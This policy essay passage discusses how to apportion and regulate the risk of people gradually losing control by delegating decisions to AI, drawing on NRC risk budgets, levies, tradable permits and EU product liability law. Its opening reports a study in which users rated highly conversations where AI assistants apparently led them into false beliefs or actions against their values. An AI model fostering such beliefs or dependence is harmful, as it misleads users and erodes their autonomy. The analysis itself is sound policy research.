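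In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect changes in the models, in who was giving feedback, or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't tell which, so we can't conclude from the increase that the risk is rising.

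The ratings are more useful as evidence about resistance. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values. This suggests that people object once they notice the harm, but that some kinds of harm are hard to notice. Opposition of the kind Jedlička expects might therefore come late.

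### What the shares would be for

People can't yet count the steps or model their effects, but they can choose a purpose for the division. Courts developed most of their rules to share out damages after a harm. That purpose is not available here, because no human court could make anyone pay if people had permanently lost their influence.

Other purposes arise before any harm occurs, and many don't require dividing the risk into shares. A regulator that issues permits needs to know how the risk would change if it refused one. A bank that wants to be able to reverse its reliance on AI needs to know which staff, records and legal powers it would have to preserve.

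A levy on delegation would need shares that add up to the total. A government could use the levy to pay for inspectors or to keep manual systems ready in case the automated ones had to be switched off. It could base each firm's payment on its revenue or on the number of decisions it had automated, much as Vermont and New York base payments on emissions. It would have to choose a unit that firms couldn't manipulate by changing how they list their steps, but it wouldn't need to know the probability of disempowerment.

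## Assigning risk to drivers, groups and running totals

A levy would raise money without stopping anyone from handing over too much control to AI. A regulator needs a limit to prevent that, but limiting each step achieves little if every step looks harmless on its own. Nuclear regulators face a similar difficulty, because a power plant operator can request one small change to its safety requirements after another.

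### Small changes to a reactor

The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide from January 2018, describes how the agency judges such requests. The operator estimates how much the change would add to the plant's core-damage frequency, the rate at which accidents that damage the reactor core are expected to happen. The NRC's response depends on the size of the increase:

| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's approach |
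|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action. The NRC treats all these numbers as approximate, and operators may use other methods to show that they comply with the underlying regulations.

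Suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 60 in a million per year, and its operator makes fifty changes that each add 0.9 in a million. Each change falls in the lowest band, but together they add 45 in a million and push the total above 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a single request for the same increase, so an operator could get around a limit on single changes by splitting a large change into small ones.

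To prevent this, the NRC asks operators to keep a running total. With each request, the operator should list the earlier changes its risk model doesn't yet include, the calculated effect of each, and any measures meant to compensate for them. Ideally the model already includes the earlier changes, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. If a request comes close to the limits, the operator should also report the trend. When an operator bundles several changes into one request, the NRC wants an assessment of each change and of all of them together.

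Comparing each step with the current state matters a great deal when steps interact. Suppose the organisation hands over its twenty sign-offs one a month. If it compares each handover alone with its original state, in which people held all twenty, no handover adds any risk, and its running total is still zero after it has lost control. If it compares the state after each handover with the state a month earlier, the fourteenth handover adds the whole loss and the others add nothing, so the total is correct. Recording the payments sign-off as two steps wouldn't change that total, although it did change the Shapley shares.

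A correct running total can still give no warning. In this example it stays at zero for thirteen months and then jumps to 100%. Counting the sign-offs people still hold gives a better warning, because after the thirteenth handover the organisation can see that people hold seven and need all seven.

A running total of probability is useful when nobody knows the threshold. If every threshold from 1 to 20 is equally likely, each handover adds 5 percentage points to the probability of loss. A rule that approves any step adding less than 6 points would approve all twenty, making the loss certain. A risk budget limits the total instead. With a budget of 20%, the organisation could make four handovers but not a fifth.

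The manager who wanted the fifth handover could fairly object that it adds no more risk than the first did. The budget limits the total but doesn't determine who should get to use it.

### What a running total for delegation would need

The NRC can use core damage as a proxy for public harm because it is a recognisable event that usually comes before any such harm. A regulator of delegation would need a similar event. One candidate is an organisation trying and failing to take a function back from an AI system. The regulator could estimate how often this happens by having organisations rehearse taking functions back.

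The regulator would also need to know the effect of each new step given the steps already taken. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect how one event's probability depends on another's. Most such estimates measure only what AI models can do, which Touzet and colleagues regard as a source of risk and not the risk itself.

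A running total kept in broad likelihood bands, like those Wisakanto and colleagues use, could also miss the gradual growth it is supposed to detect. Twenty successive increases of 10% multiply a risk by 6.7, which might not move it out of its band.

The NRC's system also relies on one operator making all the changes to a plant and one agency reviewing them. Thousands of organisations hand decisions to AI, and no agency receives a list of the handovers. Even if every bank kept a good record, each record would cover only one bank, but the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear depends on all the banks together and on much else.

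Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which AI developers model their own risks, independent experts check the models, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has decided to tolerate. They leave policymakers to set that level. If it applied to each developer separately, the system would have the same gap as a limit on each plant change. Ten developers that each just met a limit of 1% would together create a risk of about 9.6%, if their risks were independent. Policymakers would therefore have to set one limit for all developers together and divide it among them.

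Some limits can be set without estimating probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines estimates of probability with fixed requirements. The NRC, for example, expects plants to keep several layers of defence, partly because a risk model can't include failures that nobody has thought of. Likewise, a regulator could require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to prescribe without AI for a week, whatever the estimated risk. The organisation could keep people responsible for ten of its sign-offs, which would leave a margin in case the threshold is lower than it thinks.

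The NRC also warns against relying too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. A bank makes a similar substitution when it dismisses its loan officers and writes a plan for rehiring them.

### Acting on the drivers

A running total shows that risk is rising but not why. If a common driver makes the steps happen together, a regulator would do better to weaken the driver than to block one step. In the three-step model with a driver, a policy that lowered the driver's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the risk by 0.1. In more complicated cases, an analyst has to estimate how much the policy changes the driver and how much the driver changes the risk.

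Both estimates are hard to make for competition. An analyst might find that banks automate more in markets with more competitors, but cheap AI could cause both by helping new banks enter the market and making automation attractive to all banks. Better evidence would come from places where competition changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a merger or a rule that took effect in one region before another. Even then, banks that operate in both regions would blur the comparison.

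Lost skills are easier to study because organisations can run experiments. A bank could choose half of its branches at random to practise lending without AI, then test how quickly and accurately all the branches could take over. Suppose there is a 30% chance over ten years that a serious failure forces the bank to take lending decisions back from AI, and an 80% chance that its staff couldn't then make them. The risk of being unable to lend is 24%. If practice cut the 80% to 20%, the risk would fall to 6%.

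The tests could supply the 80% and the 20%, but the 30% would be a guess. That guess affects only how many percentage points practice takes off the risk. If the true figure were 10%, practice would cut the risk from 8% to 2%, which is still a reduction of three quarters. The bank can therefore learn that practice is worthwhile without knowing its total risk very well.

Someone can partly check whether a bank has a way back by looking at whether its contract lets it leave the supplier and whether it keeps its records in a form that people or another system can use. But the banks might not all be able to go back at once, since they might all count on hiring the same few retired loan officers. The NRC has a similar worry about changes that affect many components in a plant, because the components could fail together. It expects operators to phase in such changes slowly when they are unsure of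 the effects. A bank regulator could expect the same of banks, and could hold some rehearsals for all of them at the same time.

Assigning risk to drivers doesn't solve the problem of dividing it, because drivers can interact just as steps do. If people lose control only when competition is intense and fallback skills have disappeared, removing either driver would eliminate the risk, so each accounts for 100% of it. Two policies can still be compared by their cost and effect, but a pie chart of drivers would be as misleading as a pie chart of steps.

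Nobody is in charge of a driver like competition, so attributing risk to it creates no duty until a legislature gives someone the job of reducing it. If every bank also blames competition, the analyst's risk figure may serve mainly as an excuse for the banks.

### Duties that a group shares

A group can have a duty that none of its members could have alone. The twenty managers can be told, as a group, to leave at least seven sign-offs to humans. Anyone can check whether they have done so, and if they fail, their handovers together are a but-for cause of the loss of control.

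They still have to decide who keeps the seven. They could draw lots, rotate, or ask those who would gain least from automation. All three methods prevent the loss equally well, so facts about causation can't make one of them the correct choice.

The same is true of a cap. The managers could create thirteen permits, one for each safe handover, and let the holders sell them. Trading would move the permits to the managers who value automation most without changing the total. The number of permits depends on where the threshold is, which is a matter of fact, but the managers can distribute them however they agree to. If they found out that they would lose control at ten handovers instead of fourteen, they would have to cut the number to nine, but they could keep the same distribution rule.

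Permits of this kind need a common unit, which delegation lacks. If every organisation received the same number of permits, a company could double its share by splitting in two. The cap also has to cover everyone who might take a refused step, or an outsider will take it. As with conditional commitments, members have to be able to see whether the others are complying.

Firms pay into a pooled fund by a formula, and victims claim from it without anyone having to establish who caused a particular loss. Judges and legislators have already based formulas for other harms on length of exposure (*Barker*), market share (*Sindell*) and emissions (New York's climate law). A charge for each function a firm delegates would give it a reason to delegate less, but a formula based on revenue would not. Like the levy, a fund for delegation would have to spend its money before any loss of control, for example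 on rehearsals.

### What European liability law covers

Companies already use agreed shares when several of them are liable for one injury, and the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), includes an example. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies responsible for a defective product must compensate the people it injures even if they took reasonable care. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid can pursue the others under national law.

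A manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a small firm that supplied it with a defective software component. If the manufacturer pays the victim, the small firm's final share is then zero, even though the victim could have claimed the whole amount from the small firm. The contract sets that share, regardless of how much the component contributed to the injury.

The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. It must also presume the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works inside. The company can try to rebut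 these presumptions.

Presumptions help when evidence is missing, but an outcome can be overdetermined even when everyone has all the evidence. Suppose a hospital gives a drug if either of two AI systems approves the dose. Both systems are defective and approve a fatal dose, and the patient dies. Each supplier can argue that the patient would have died anyway because of the other system. The directive doesn't define a causal link, so the judges would still have to choose between the but-for test and something like Wright's. The directive doesn't reduce a company's liability when someone else's act also caused the damage, but this helps the family only after the court has accepted that the company's defect was a cause.

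Harm from delegation across a whole economy is mostly outside the directive, which applies mainly to companies that make or supply products. A bank that develops its own AI system counts as a manufacturer, but one that only buys and uses a system isn't liable. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. They can't claim for a refused loan or a loss of political influence. The product must also be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but the systems involved in gradual disempowerment could all work as their makers intended.

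National governments may set up pooled funds to compensate victims who can't recover from anyone, for instance because the liable company has gone bankrupt. The directive provides for these funds only where a defective product caused the damage.

The directive is also taking effect unevenly. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, so Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two sets of rules will run side by side for about ten years. In the United Kingdom, Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting until January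 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

### The withdrawn directive and its possible return

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes as focused on fault and causality. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under specific conditions. In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official withdrawal notice to 6 October 2025.

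Italy has since adopted a similar idea on its own. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, courts can order disclosure of system logs and other records. They also presume that a breach of the EU's AI Act caused the damage unless the defendant rebuts this. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes the presumption as applying where the damage "derives from" the breach, which leaves unclear what a claimant must show first.

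The Italian rule could apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that make it, so it comes closer to covering delegation than the Product Liability Directive does. But it applies only if someone has broken the AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems don't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028. It wouldn't cover a bank that automates its lending lawfully. Even if ten thousand banks each broke a rule, a claimant would still need a loss of her own that a court could connect with one of them.

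In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers, but gradual disempowerment has no single manufacturer or site of harm. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

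Supporters of new rules also want to settle who is responsible along an AI system's "value chain", meaning the companies that build, adapt, sell and use it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed this difficulty with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Better rules for the value chain would help a person harmed by one system, but they would not add up the effects of thousands of separate systems that different organisations use side by side. Class actions don't add up these effects either. Every EU country must now have a procedure for collective consumer claims, but it brings together many victims of a product, and delegation needs a procedure that brings together many contributors.

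The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each category, including human oversight of high-risk systems. Those duties could keep a bank's staff involved in its lending decisions. But they work like the NRC's limits without the running total, because every bank could comply while the number of banks able to lend without AI fell to zero.
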